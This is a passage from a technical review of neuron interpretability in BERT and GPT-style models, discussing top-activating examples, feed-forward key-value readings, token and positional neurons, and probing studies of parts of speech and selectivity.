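Because many dimensions rose and fell together, Nikolaev and Padó examined combinations of dimensions rather than single ones. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of dimensions that vary most across sentences. The first component explained more than half of the variance at the sentence token, but only 3% at the root in layer 3. For each of the first five components, they read the sentences with the highest and lowest scores.

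In layer 3, the sentences at the extremes of each component mostly shared a particular verb. In one component it was "said", together with quotation marks. In another it was "know" with a subject such as "I" or "you", and in others it was "have" or forms of "go" and "come". In layer 6, imperatives and verbs of creation, such as "make" and "build", also appeared at the extremes. The first component in layer 6 correlated with sentence length at −0.62. A component in layer 11 also correlated with length, at 0.57, and the sentences at one end of it were technical instructions such as recipes.

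The sentence token had components for short quotations, for narrative sentences with a first-person subject, and for sentences that open a quotation mark without closing it. The last component makes sense because Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to judge whether one passage followed another, and an unclosed quotation mark is a good clue that the speech continues. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that even the upper layers mostly encode surface properties like these, with little sign of systematic distinctions in meaning.

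This supports the view that punctuation and pronouns strongly affect BERT's internal vectors, but it doesn't show whether a neuron fires at a comma or at a pronoun. The researchers read the vectors only at the root and at the sentence token, so they could detect a first-person subject only through its effect on another token.

### What the highest activations leave out

Nikolaev and Padó found that the two ends of a component were often unrelated, and they suspected that sentences with middling scores might form further classes. Later studies of other models show that a single neuron can also respond to different kinds of text at different activation levels. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) examined a neuron in the model Pythia-12B that reacts strongly to phrases such as "for example", and found that it responds primarily to such phrases only when its activation is above 5.

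*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) found hidden-state dimensions whose highest values are misleading. When the researchers ran news articles through a Llama model, one dimension mainly tracked science and technology. Articles near its average for that topic were about microchips and processors, but those near the upper boundary were partly about business, mentioning subscription plans and a stock exchange listing. Someone who read only the articles with the highest values could have called it a business dimension.

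The highest activation found in a corpus may also be far below the highest value a dimension can reach. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, used an optimisation algorithm to find the input vector that maximised each of 924 BERT dimensions. These vectors produced an average value of 42.5, while the most activating word in BERT's vocabulary produced 1.3. Baeumel and colleagues therefore warn against inferring a dimension's meaning from its most activating word. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the constructed vectors are very different from those of real words and BERT never receives anything like them in normal use.

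Top-activating examples also make it hard to choose the right label, because they leave out inputs on which the neuron doesn't fire. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that judging a label by the top examples alone favours labels that are too broad. If a neuron fires only on pets, "animal" fits all of its top examples as well as "pet" does. Judging a label only by coverage, the share of the category on which the neuron fires, favours labels that are too narrow, such as "dog".

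The hypothetical comma neuron from earlier, which fires on 99 of a text's 500 commas and on one other token, illustrates this. Suppose the other token is a semicolon, the text has 1,200 punctuation marks in all, and 110 of the commas separate items in a list, including all 99 on which the neuron fires. The overlap score in the last column is the number of tokens that have the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that meet at least one of those conditions.

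| Label | Firing tokens that fit the label | Coverage of the category | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 100% | 8% | 8% |
| Comma | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Comma in a list | 99% | 90% | 89% |

This neuron is much closer to a detector of list commas than to the general punctuation neuron its top examples suggest, but only the other two columns show this. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks on 18 measures, testing whether a score drops when a label becomes too broad or too narrow. The overlap score is one of the five that passed both.

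Labels for real neurons can be similarly inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested a neuron that GPT-4 had proposed labeling "days of the week". The neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it didn't fire on days without "on" before them. The preposition seems to have been part of what it detected.

### Sampling more widely

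The simplest remedy for a lack of examples with mid-range activations is to collect some. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024), a study of a Claude model, divided the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into equal intervals and sampled random examples from each, in addition to the examples that activated the feature most.

Sampling from a feature's whole range of activations does not always give a better description than using only its top examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares descriptions written each way by having a language model use them to predict which new texts would activate the feature. For one feature, the whole-range description reached 93% accuracy and the top-example description 74%. For another, about food, the top-example description reached 89% and the whole-range description 54%, hardly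 better than guessing, because the weaker activations obscured a pattern that was clear in the top examples. Reading both kinds of sample is safer than relying on one.

To measure coverage, researchers need texts that were not chosen for activating the neuron. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a language model to write new texts similar to a feature's activating examples, then counts how many of them activate the feature. Some features with a clear meaning did poorly on this test. For commas, researchers don't need generated text, because they can search an ordinary corpus for every comma and count how often the neuron fires.

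Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which requires keeping the datasets separate. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines strongly activating texts from chat conversations and web pages into one collection. The combined collection offers more varied examples but, like the pooled corpora of Oba and colleagues, cannot show whether a label found in one source holds in the other.

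Separate corpora may share the same misleading correlations. In most written English, a comma coincides with a boundary between phrases, so a neuron that detects the boundary will look like a comma neuron on Wikipedia, in novels and on Quora. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models develop during training, calls for controlled changes that preserve the proposed mechanism and break the competing ones. Researchers could delete the comma from "When he left, she stayed" to see whether the neuron still fires at the boundary, then put a comma inside a number such as "3,072" to see whether it fires there.

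## What feed-forward neurons detect in GPT-style models

The studies of BERT's top-activating sentences mostly measured hidden-state dimensions. Researchers have examined feed-forward neurons more closely in GPT-style models, which predict each token from the tokens to its left. They have found neurons that fire on a single word, at the end of a sentence or at certain positions in a text. Some of these findings may also hold for BERT, but others make sense only in a model that predicts the next token.

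### Keys and values

We can write the feed-forward sublayer as a sum with one term for each neuron:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ GELU(kᵢ·x + bᵢ) vᵢ + b2

Here kᵢ is neuron i's row of W1, bᵢ is its entry in b1, and vᵢ is its column of W2. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls the row a key and the column a value. The key acts as a pattern detector, and the neuron adds its value, multiplied by its activation, to the layer's output. If a neuron's activation is 3 at a comma and 0 at the word before it, the neuron adds three times its value to the comma's vector and nothing to the word's.

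The terms "key" and "value" come from memory networks, which compare an input with stored keys and return a weighted average of the corresponding values. The weights sum to 1, so a strong match with one key reduces the weight of the others. The activations of feed-forward neurons don't have to sum to 1, and hundreds of neurons can be active at the same token.

This rewriting is exact, so it applies to BERT as much as to GPT-2. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same sum. But researchers have to test whether any key matches a pattern people would recognise, and whether any value has a meaning, because the algebra doesn't show either.

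### What activates a neuron

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model uses ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU that turns every negative sum into zero. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 out of 65,536, and computed each neuron's activation on fragments of every training sentence (the first word, the first two words and so on). For each neuron, one graduate student in language processing read the 25 fragments with the highest activations and noted any pattern that at least three of them shared.

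The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. Between 65% and 80% of the fragments fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in the first layer fired on fragments ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 13 fired in the middle of time ranges, as in "between 3 pm and 7". The top fragments for a neuron in layer 16 were all about television shows. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow, such as a shared last word, while shared topics were more common in layers 10 to 16.

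These figures have the same weaknesses as the lists for BERT. Geva and colleagues gave their annotators no random directions for comparison, and all their text came from one source. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron doesn't suggest that each neuron detects a single feature, although some patterns overlap. For one neuron, the annotators listed "ends with the word 'press'" and "related to the press or news" as separate patterns.

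A second experiment gives better evidence for the difference between layers. The researchers took the top 50 fragments for each of 1,600 neurons and deleted the first token, the last token or a random one. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. Neurons in the lower layers therefore depend more on the last token, so those layers are the natural place to look for a neuron that fires on every comma.

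### What a neuron adds to the prediction

A GPT-style model predicts the next token by comparing its final hidden state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can compare a neuron's value with the same vectors to see which tokens it makes more likely. If a neuron has activation m and value v, and e is the vector for a token, the neuron multiplies that token's probability by

exp(m · (e·v))

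before the model rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With e·v = 0.5 and an activation of 2, the factor is about 2.7. With e·v = −0.5 it is about 0.37. The calculation assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which Geva and colleagues themselves call a naive assumption.

For each neuron in the Wikipedia model, the researchers compared the token that its value promoted most with the word that followed its top fragment, the piece of text that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but in the upper layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of its top 50 fragments, as in "owing in large part".

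Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) followed up in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* by asking annotators to look for concepts among the 30 tokens that each value promoted most. They sampled 160 neurons from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and this time compared them with random vectors. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens belonged to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the shares were 55.1% and 22.7%. Values therefore have more recognisable content than random vectors, though in GPT-2 most of their top tokens still fitted no concept.

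One value in the Wikipedia model promoted "Her", "She", "Their" and "they", and one in GPT-2 promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and "who". These lists describe what the neurons add to the prediction (their values), not what activates them (their keys). A neuron that promotes "she" is most useful just before a pronoun, perhaps after a full stop, and may never fire on a pronoun. Reports of pronoun neurons therefore need to specify whether they describe keys or values.

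Single neurons also rarely determine a prediction alone. In at least 68% of examples in the 2020 study, the token a feed-forward sublayer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. When at least one neuron agreed with the sublayer, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual neurons may store very common patterns. If so, closed-class words are more likely than most words to have their own neurons.

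### Neurons for one word

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for neurons that detect single tokens. They ran more than five million tokens of varied text through OPT, Meta's family of GPT-style models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and recorded which neurons fired. The models use ReLU, so a neuron counts as firing when its activation is above zero.

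To count as a token detector, a neuron had to pass two tests. At least 95% of its activations had to come from a group of one to five tokens, and it had to fire at least 95% of the time on each token in the group. The earlier hypothetical neuron that fires on 99 of a text's 500 commas would fail the second test.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, a tiny share of its neurons, since a single layer has more than 35,000. Most respond to variants of one word, with and without a capital or a preceding space. One neuron in layer 10 fires on "he", "him" and "himself" in several spellings. This is good evidence that a neuron can detect particular pronouns, but this one doesn't detect pronouns as a category, because its group doesn't include "she" or "they". The other three detectors the researchers illustrate respond to forms of "title", "weather" and "school".

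Detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. No layer of the largest model detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together detect more than 10,000. A researcher who found no comma neuron in one layer would therefore have learned little about whether other layers have one.

More than 80% of the token detectors also make the model less likely to predict the words that trigger them. The "school" neuron promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" and suppresses "school" and "schools". Voita and colleagues' explanation is that the model starts each position with a vector that represents the current word and has to end with one that predicts the next word, so the current word's identity interferes with that prediction.

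Other neurons never fired. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% stayed inactive across a sample of over 20 million tokens. They may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. A researcher who picks neurons at random from these layers will often find nothing to interpret.

### Neurons for position

Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose firing depends on a token's position in the text. They measured this with mutual information, which is zero if a neuron fires equally often at every position and higher the better position predicts whether it fires. In the 125-million-parameter model, ten neurons in the second layer each switch on and off over regular stretches of positions, staggered so that together they cover all 2,048 positions. The pattern is the same for Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code, so vocabulary cannot explain it, as it might explain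 a pattern seen in a single passage, such as the one in Ecco's figure.

Some neurons that the researchers call positional have less clear patterns. The threshold for mutual information was 0.05, so a neuron that fired on 65% of tokens in the first half of a text and 30% in the second would pass, with a score of about 0.06 (using natural logarithms). The researchers therefore separate strong patterns from weak ones.

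The strong positional neurons are a problem for the key-value reading. Their keys don't respond to any pattern in the words, and their values don't seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons, including these, but that doesn't mean every neuron links a textual pattern to likely next words.

### Punctuation that ends a sentence

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from a list of more than 100 features and looked for neurons that detect them. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present, but allowed each probe to use only a few neurons. A probe limited to one neuron identifies the neuron that best predicts the feature. They applied the method to seven models from the Pythia family, one of which has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, the same number as BERT-base.

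Researchers found feed-forward neurons in GPT-style models that always fire on punctuation that ends a sentence. The values of these neurons make most capitalised tokens more likely, especially words such as "Finally" and "However", and make most lower-case tokens less likely. But they also promote the lower-case tokens "amazon" and "wordpress", probably because a full stop inside a web address often comes before a site's name. The key-value reading fits these neurons well, because the key detects a full stop and the value promotes what often follows one.

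The study also found that a probe alone can mislead. For each of 21 two-word expressions, such as "prime factors", the researchers found neurons that separated the expression almost perfectly from its two words in other combinations. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", yet on a very large corpus, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were fragments of German words. Three neurons for "social security" each fired on many other things, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly, which is consistent with superposition.

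The best single neurons in a layer still predicted the two-word expressions better than the best randomly weighted combinations of that layer's neurons. Bolukbasi's annotators had found no such advantage for BERT's hidden-state dimensions. The tests are different, but the result fits the theoretical argument that the activation function gives feed-forward neurons a special status.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that models need comma neurons. The researchers found no small set of neurons for particular prefixes and suffixes, and suggest that a token's own vector already contains this information. A comma's vector likewise already contains the information that the token is a comma. Comma neurons are still possible, since the token detectors in OPT show that some neurons track a token's identity anyway. But a neuron that distinguishes between kinds of commas would add information that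 the comma's own vector lacks.

### A semicolon and comma neuron

Neuron 827 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small may be an example. Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of units in language models, lists three labels for it, at least two of them from users. One label names semicolons, commas before a preposition and commas at the end of a quotation. Another names commas and semicolons in general, together with "but", "as" and "in fact". The third describes conjunctions and punctuation that connect phrases. The labels sound alike, but they predict different activations:

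| Token | Semicolons and certain commas | Commas, semicolons, "but", "as", "in fact" | Links between phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolon between two clauses | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Comma in "She left, with a smile" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Comma in "3,072" | Doesn't fire | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| "but" between two clauses | Doesn't fire | Fires | Fires |

Neuronpedia lists no activations for the neuron, so readers cannot use it to check which label is right. A researcher could test the labels by running a few hundred sentences of each kind through GPT-2.

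The label about prepositions cannot be literally correct. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the neuron's response to the comma in "She left, with a smile" cannot depend on "with". The neuron can respond only to something earlier in the text that makes a preposition likely. A neuron in BERT could respond to the preposition itself, and a researcher could test this by changing the word after the comma.

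Neuron responses to commas that end quotations may have a simpler explanation. GPT-2's vocabulary includes a single token for a comma followed by a closing quotation mark. A neuron could fire on that token and not on ordinary commas without using context. BERT always splits the two marks, so it would need context to make the same distinction.

### Context in the first layer

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found that even first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small can depend on the surrounding text, because they come after an attention sublayer that has already mixed in information from earlier tokens. Gibson worked out from the model's weights which earlier words raise or lower a neuron's input.

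The difficulty is that attention weights depend on the whole text. Each token gets a score based on its position and identity, and the model divides this score by the total for all visible tokens. Gibson found that the total is fairly stable for heads that spread their attention widely. He therefore measured it once, on a sample text, and treated it as a constant. The input that six such heads together send to neuron j is then approximately

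Σᵢ pᵢ · cⱼ(xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight of position i and cⱼ(xᵢ) is a fixed contribution from the token at that position. Sorting the vocabulary by cⱼ shows what kind of text the neuron prefers.

In the main example, neuron 704, "Favour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise the neuron's input, and "color", "mom" and "Texas" lower it, so it distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Gibson calculated these contributions with "the" as the current token, so the neuron can respond differently to the same word in a British and an American text. A first-layer comma neuron might do the same, and a researcher who tested it only on American news would not notice.

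Whether first-layer neurons can use context depends on the architecture. Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel, so its first-layer neurons receive information only about the current token. Like GPT-2, BERT applies attention first, and its neurons could use context from both sides of the token.

### Surveys of whole models

A neuron that recurs in models trained from different random starts is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starts. Across 100 million tokens, only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close match in the other models. Most of these universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Looking for matches is therefore a useful way to find interpretable neurons, but the results suggest that they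 are a minority.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse, disproportionately so in the first layer. A comma neuron found in several separately trained copies of BERT would be more convincing than one found in a single copy.

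Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automatically generated explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. They showed GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activations and asked for a short explanation. A model then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on text, and they scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

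OpenAI's post *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. This was partly because GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did. But scores improved when the researchers trained models with different activation functions, so the neurons themselves also contributed to the low scores.

A high score does not show that an explanation is correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about. It checked whether each neuron fired on all texts that fitted its explanation and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation affected how the model handled the concept. Even these explanations had high error rates, and changing the activations had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

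### What could carry over to BERT

The evidence about keys is the most likely to apply to BERT. Neurons in both BERT and GPT-style models can detect a word, a position or a type of text, although BERT's can also use the tokens to the right. Geva and colleagues expected in 2020 that their findings would hold for BERT but did not test this, and in 2022 they again left masked-word models to future work. In their work on knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues found that individual feed-forward neurons in BERT can at least affect how the model recalls facts.

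Evidence about values depends much more on left-to-right prediction. At a comma, GPT-2 has to predict the next word. BERT is trained to make a prediction at a visible comma only when the comma is among the 1.5% of tokens that are selected but left unchanged, and the right answer is then the comma itself. Training would therefore favor a last-layer comma neuron in BERT that promotes the comma, whereas OPT's token detectors usually suppress the words they detect. In earlier layers, BERT can use a comma neuron's output to help predict masked words nearby. Those layers could also contain counterparts to Pythia's sentence-end neurons, but their values would be harder to interpret because attention has to carry the information to another token first. BERT also transforms its last hidden state once more before comparing it with the vocabulary, so comparing a neuron's value directly with the vocabulary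 skips a step.

Positional neurons are plausible in BERT because it adds a position vector to every token. GPT-style models have another source of position information, because they process text from left to right and the number of visible tokens grows with each position. Voita and colleagues trained a small model of this kind without position vectors, and it still developed positional neurons. BERT lacks this second source because the whole text is visible at every position.

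Neurons in many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, are harder to compare with BERT's because their activation function's output is multiplied by a second factor, which can be negative. If the activation function gives 2, a second factor of 1 adds twice the neuron's value vector to the output, and a second factor of −1 subtracts the same amount. The same neuron could make pronouns more likely in one context and less likely in another, so its highest and lowest activations need separate labels. BERT, GPT-2, OPT and Pythia don't have this second factor.

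The OPT results may not apply to BERT. Voita and colleagues found that the 350-million-parameter model had no inactive neurons and that its neurons did not specialise in a few tokens, unlike those in the other models. They point to one design difference, which is that this model normalises each token's vector after the attention and feed-forward sublayers, while the other OPT models do so before. BERT also normalises afterwards. Token detectors were also more common in larger models, and BERT-base is smaller than every OPT model in the study. A search for comma detectors in BERT could therefore find very few even if the largest OPT model had many.

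## Predicting parts of speech from selected neurons

In their study of Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues started with a feature, such as the end of a sentence, and looked for the neurons that best predict it. Researchers had been taking this approach with BERT since 2020, mostly for parts of speech. It requires a text in which every word already has a label, such as "noun", "personal pronoun" or "comma". Because the labels also cover the words on which a neuron stays inactive, the method can detect what top-activating examples leave out. Alammar applied it to feed-forward neurons, but the other studies measured hidden-state dimensions.

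### From classifier weights to a ranking

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, developed a way to rank dimensions by how much they help to predict a label. They used it on recurrent networks, mainly ones trained to translate, and Durrani and colleagues later applied it to BERT. The researchers run the labelled text through the model, record the vector z of each word, and train a linear probe to predict the word's tag from it. The probe has one weight for every pair of a dimension and a tag. If θₜ is the list of weights for tag t, the probability it gives to that tag is

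P(t | z) = exp(θₜ·z) / Σₛ exp(θₛ·z)

where the sum runs over all the tags. Training minimises

−Σ log P(correct tag) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct tags low probabilities. The other two penalise large weights and together are called an elastic net. Suppose two dimensions are always equal, and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them to recognise pronouns. The λ₁ penalty is 2λ₁ however the probe divides the weight. The λ₂ penalty is 4λ₂ if one dimension has all the weight and 2λ₂ if each has a weight of 1. So the λ₂ term spreads weight over dimensions that carry the same information. The λ₁ term pushes the weights of unhelpful dimensions to zero.

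To rank the dimensions, the algorithm sorts each tag's weights by absolute value and takes the largest until they make up a small percentage of that tag's total. It combines the dimensions chosen for all the tags into one list, then raises the percentage and adds the newly chosen dimensions to the end. The researchers then train a new probe on only the first N dimensions and increase N until its accuracy is close to the full probe's.

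A dimension can rank high for the pronoun tag without having high values on pronouns. Because the algorithm ignores the signs of the weights, the dimension may instead be high on verbs and help the probe rule pronouns out. The rank also depends on the scale of the dimension's values. If we multiplied them all by ten, the probe could make the same predictions with a weight a tenth as large, and the dimension would rank lower.

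In the translation model, a probe using all neurons tagged 93.5% of English words correctly. When Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top 20% of neurons and set the rest to zero, without retraining the probe, accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 21.5% for the bottom 20%. With retraining, the figures were 91.2% and 87.2%. The lowest-ranked neurons therefore still held most of the information needed for tagging, although the first probe had hardly used them.

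Even the full probe was only slightly more accurate than giving each word its most frequent tag, which uses no neurons and was correct 91.6% of the time.

### Recognising words instead of categories

A probe can get most tags right if it can identify the word from its vector. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task in 2019 to measure this. Each word type is given a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "she" might always be tagged as a verb and "he" as an adjective. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

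Suppose we test two probes on 1,000 words:

| Probe | Correct real tags | Correct random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 900 | 5 points |
| B | 920 | 600 | 32 points |

Probe A is more accurate, but it can recognise individual words so well that it needs almost no information about grammar. Probe B provides better evidence that the vectors group words by part of speech.

Selectivity cannot distinguish a probe that has found a comma feature from one that has memorised the comma, though. The real and control tasks both require the probe to recognise the comma and always give it one fixed label, which is "comma" in the real task and, say, "adverb" in the control task. These are the same problem, so both probes get the same score.

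For pronouns the two tasks do differ, because "he" and "she" share a real tag but usually not a random one. A more direct test would be to train the probe on text where "he", "she" and "we" are the only pronouns and see whether it tags "they" as a pronoun. A probe that had only memorised words would have no basis for doing so.

### Four hundred dimensions in BERT

Durrani and colleagues trained a single probe on all 9,984 hidden-state dimensions of BERT-base for each of four sets of labels. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked dimensions that came within about half a percentage point of the full probe's accuracy.

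| Labels | Number of tags | Dimensions needed | Accuracy with these | Accuracy with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 44 | 400 (4%) | 95.86% | 96.04% |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 (4%) | 92.12% | 92.09% |
| Phrase boundaries | 22 | 1,000 (10%) | 94.99% | 95.01% |
| Detailed syntactic tags | 1,272 | 1,500 (15%) | 92.36% | 92.16% |

If they accepted a larger loss, 250 dimensions were enough to tag 93.70% of words with the right part of speech.

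Selectivity for parts of speech rose from 14.45 points with all dimensions to 31.68 with the best 400, because accuracy on the random tags fell from about 82% to 64% while accuracy on the real tags hardly changed. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller probe memorises less. They are surely right, but the choice of dimensions may have little to do with it. The full probe has about 439,000 weights and the small one 17,600, so the small one has less capacity to memorise words whichever dimensions it uses. A probe trained on 400 random dimensions would have shown how much of the rise was due to size, but the researchers reported selectivity only for the full set and the selected one.

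The 400 dimensions serve all 44 tags together. To compare individual tags, the team counted how many dimensions the algorithm selected for each. Interjections and the tag for "to" needed fewer than plural proper nouns did, in BERT and in the three other models they tested. They conclude that closed-class words need fewer dimensions than nouns and adjectives. (Interjections are an odd example, since speakers coin new ones freely and linguists usually treat them as an open class.)

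The tag for "to" may need few neurons because the probe only has to recognise one word. In the Penn Treebank, the collection of labelled text used here, every "to" has this tag, whether it introduces an infinitive or a place. Plural proper nouns, by comparison, include thousands of different names. Commas also have their own tag. Durrani and colleagues don't discuss punctuation, but in the earlier translation study, Dalvi and colleagues counted the top neurons that make up 25% of a tag's weight. They found fewer than ten for the full stop, compared with several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives. I expect a similarly small number for the comma in BERT.

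Even if a probe could identify commas from a small number of dimensions, none of those dimensions would have to be specific to commas. For example, 15 dimensions that are each either on or off can form 32,768 patterns, enough to give every token in BERT's vocabulary its own. A linear probe could pick out the comma's pattern perfectly, even though each dimension would be on for about half the vocabulary.

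The comparison with XLNet, a language model of the same size as BERT, suggests that BERT's dimensions overlap in this way to some extent. Both models needed about 400 dimensions for parts of speech, but XLNet used far fewer for each tag, so each of BERT's dimensions must be used for more tags on average. If every tag used 30 of the 400, for example, the average dimension would be used for 3.3 tags. This makes it less likely that BERT has hidden-state dimensions reserved for pronouns.

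The dimensions for personal pronouns were concentrated in different layers in different models, while those for foreign words were mostly in the final layers of all four models. In BERT, the best dimensions for predicting parts of speech as a whole came from every layer.

### Ecco's probe of feed-forward neurons

Alammar trained linear probes on the 3,072 feed-forward neurons of each BERT layer, and separate probes on the 768 hidden-state dimensions for comparison. He took 10,000 tokens of English text with part-of-speech labels, used 67% for training and tested on the rest. Each figure is the average of five runs.

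| Layer | Feed-forward accuracy | Feed-forward selectivity | Hidden-state accuracy | Hidden-state selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | – | – | 87.6% | 6.1 |
| 0 | 90.5% | 9.1 | 92.2% | 13.6 |
| 1 | 93.3% | 14.8 | 93.6% | 17.9 |
| 2 | 87.3% | 35.9 | 94.2% | 20.9 |
| 3 | 84.7% | 34.6 | 94.7% | 23.9 |
| 4 | 94.2% | 18.9 | 94.9% | 27.5 |
| 5 | 94.6% | 22.2 | 94.8% | 31.5 |
| 11 | 87.9% | 36.5 | 89.0% | 36.7 |

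In most layers of BERT, part of speech is about as easy to predict from the feed-forward neurons as from the hidden states. This is the most direct evidence from these probing studies that the neurons carry grammatical information. But each probe uses all 3,072 neurons and Alammar did not rank them, so the accuracy could come from a few specialised neurons or from thousands that each contribute a little.

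The selectivity of 9.1 is the important number for first-layer pronoun groups, like the one in Ecco's figure. A probe can identify words so easily in layer 0 that its 90.5% accuracy is little evidence of whether the neurons represent pronouns as a category. A factor that is active on "I", "he" and "they" might combine neurons for the separate words or contain neurons that respond to all three, and the probe would be accurate in both cases. The input vectors alone gave 87.6%, so most of the information was available before the first layer, and similar input vectors could still explain such a group.

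The results for layers 2 and 3 are puzzling. The feed-forward probe's accuracy drops to 84.7% in layer 3, ten points below the hidden-state probe, and then recovers in layer 4. Alammar suggests that different sublayers may hold different parts of the grammatical information, which accumulates in the hidden states. This is possible because hidden states can retain information from earlier layers.

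However, accuracy on the random tags falls from about 79% in layer 1 to 50% in layer 3, a much larger drop than on the real tags, and rises again to 75% in layer 4. The neurons in layers 2 and 3 may carry less information about word identity, or the probes may have learned less there. All the probes trained for 50 passes over the data with the same learning rate, which might not suit layers whose activations have a different scale. Rescaling the activations and training for longer would help tell these explanations apart. Until then, the high selectivity in these layers is weak evidence for neurons that specialise in grammar.

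Comparisons between the two kinds of unit also have to account for how many there are of each. The feed-forward probe has four times as many inputs, and therefore four times as many weights, so it can memorise more easily. That alone could explain why its selectivity is lower in most layers.

### The Gaussian probe

A linear probe's weights describe how one classifier used the dimensions, but different weights might have worked as well. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, instead chose dimensions by how well a probe performs using only those dimensions. They expected this to be less sensitive to correlations and differences in scale.

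The obvious way to do this is too slow. Finding the best single dimension of 768 means training 768 probes. Finding the best partner for it takes another 767, and a list of 50 dimensions takes more than 37,000. The researchers avoided this with a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of a grammatical attribute, such as past or present for tense, they fitted a normal distribution to the vectors h of the words with that value:

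p(h | v) = N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

μᵥ contains the average of every dimension, and Σᵥ describes how much the dimensions vary and how they vary together. A probe for dimensions 5 and 90 alone uses only the entries of μᵥ and Σᵥ for those two. Bayes' rule then turns the densities into probabilities. Suppose a dimension averages 1 on past-tense verbs and −1 on present-tense verbs, with a variance of 1 for both, and the two tenses are equally common. A verb with the value 0.5 is exp(1) ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the past-tense distribution as under the present-tense one, so the probe gives the past tense a probability of 73%.

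The selection is greedy. It starts with the dimension that best predicts the attribute on held-out text, then repeatedly adds the dimension that most improves the prediction. If two dimensions are copies of each other, the second adds nothing once the first is selected. The result is a small set of complementary dimensions, which may leave out many others that respond to the same attribute.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the probe to the final layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages. On average, the probe needed about 35 of the 768 hidden-state dimensions to predict one attribute, and more added little. For English tense, two dimensions separated most past forms from present ones. BERT spreads grammatical information over more dimensions than fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every context. The probe needed only about ten dimensions for fastText.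 With just two, it got about twice as much information from fastText as from BERT, though the difference was small by 50 dimensions.

We can't compare the 35 dimensions directly with Durrani's 400, which cover 44 tags and all layers. We also can't learn much about pronouns or commas from the 35. The team dropped every attribute value with fewer than 100 different words, because the probe might not model it accurately. This mostly removed function words, and an English pronoun category would almost certainly be too small to keep. Commas have no tense, number or case for the probe to predict.

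The normal distribution is a strong assumption. The researchers found pairs of fastText dimensions that were informative about Portuguese number but did not look normally distributed, and their method had missed one such pair. When they added many dimensions, the estimated information sometimes fell, although extra dimensions cannot remove information. They therefore reported the highest estimate for any subset of dimensions as a lower bound.

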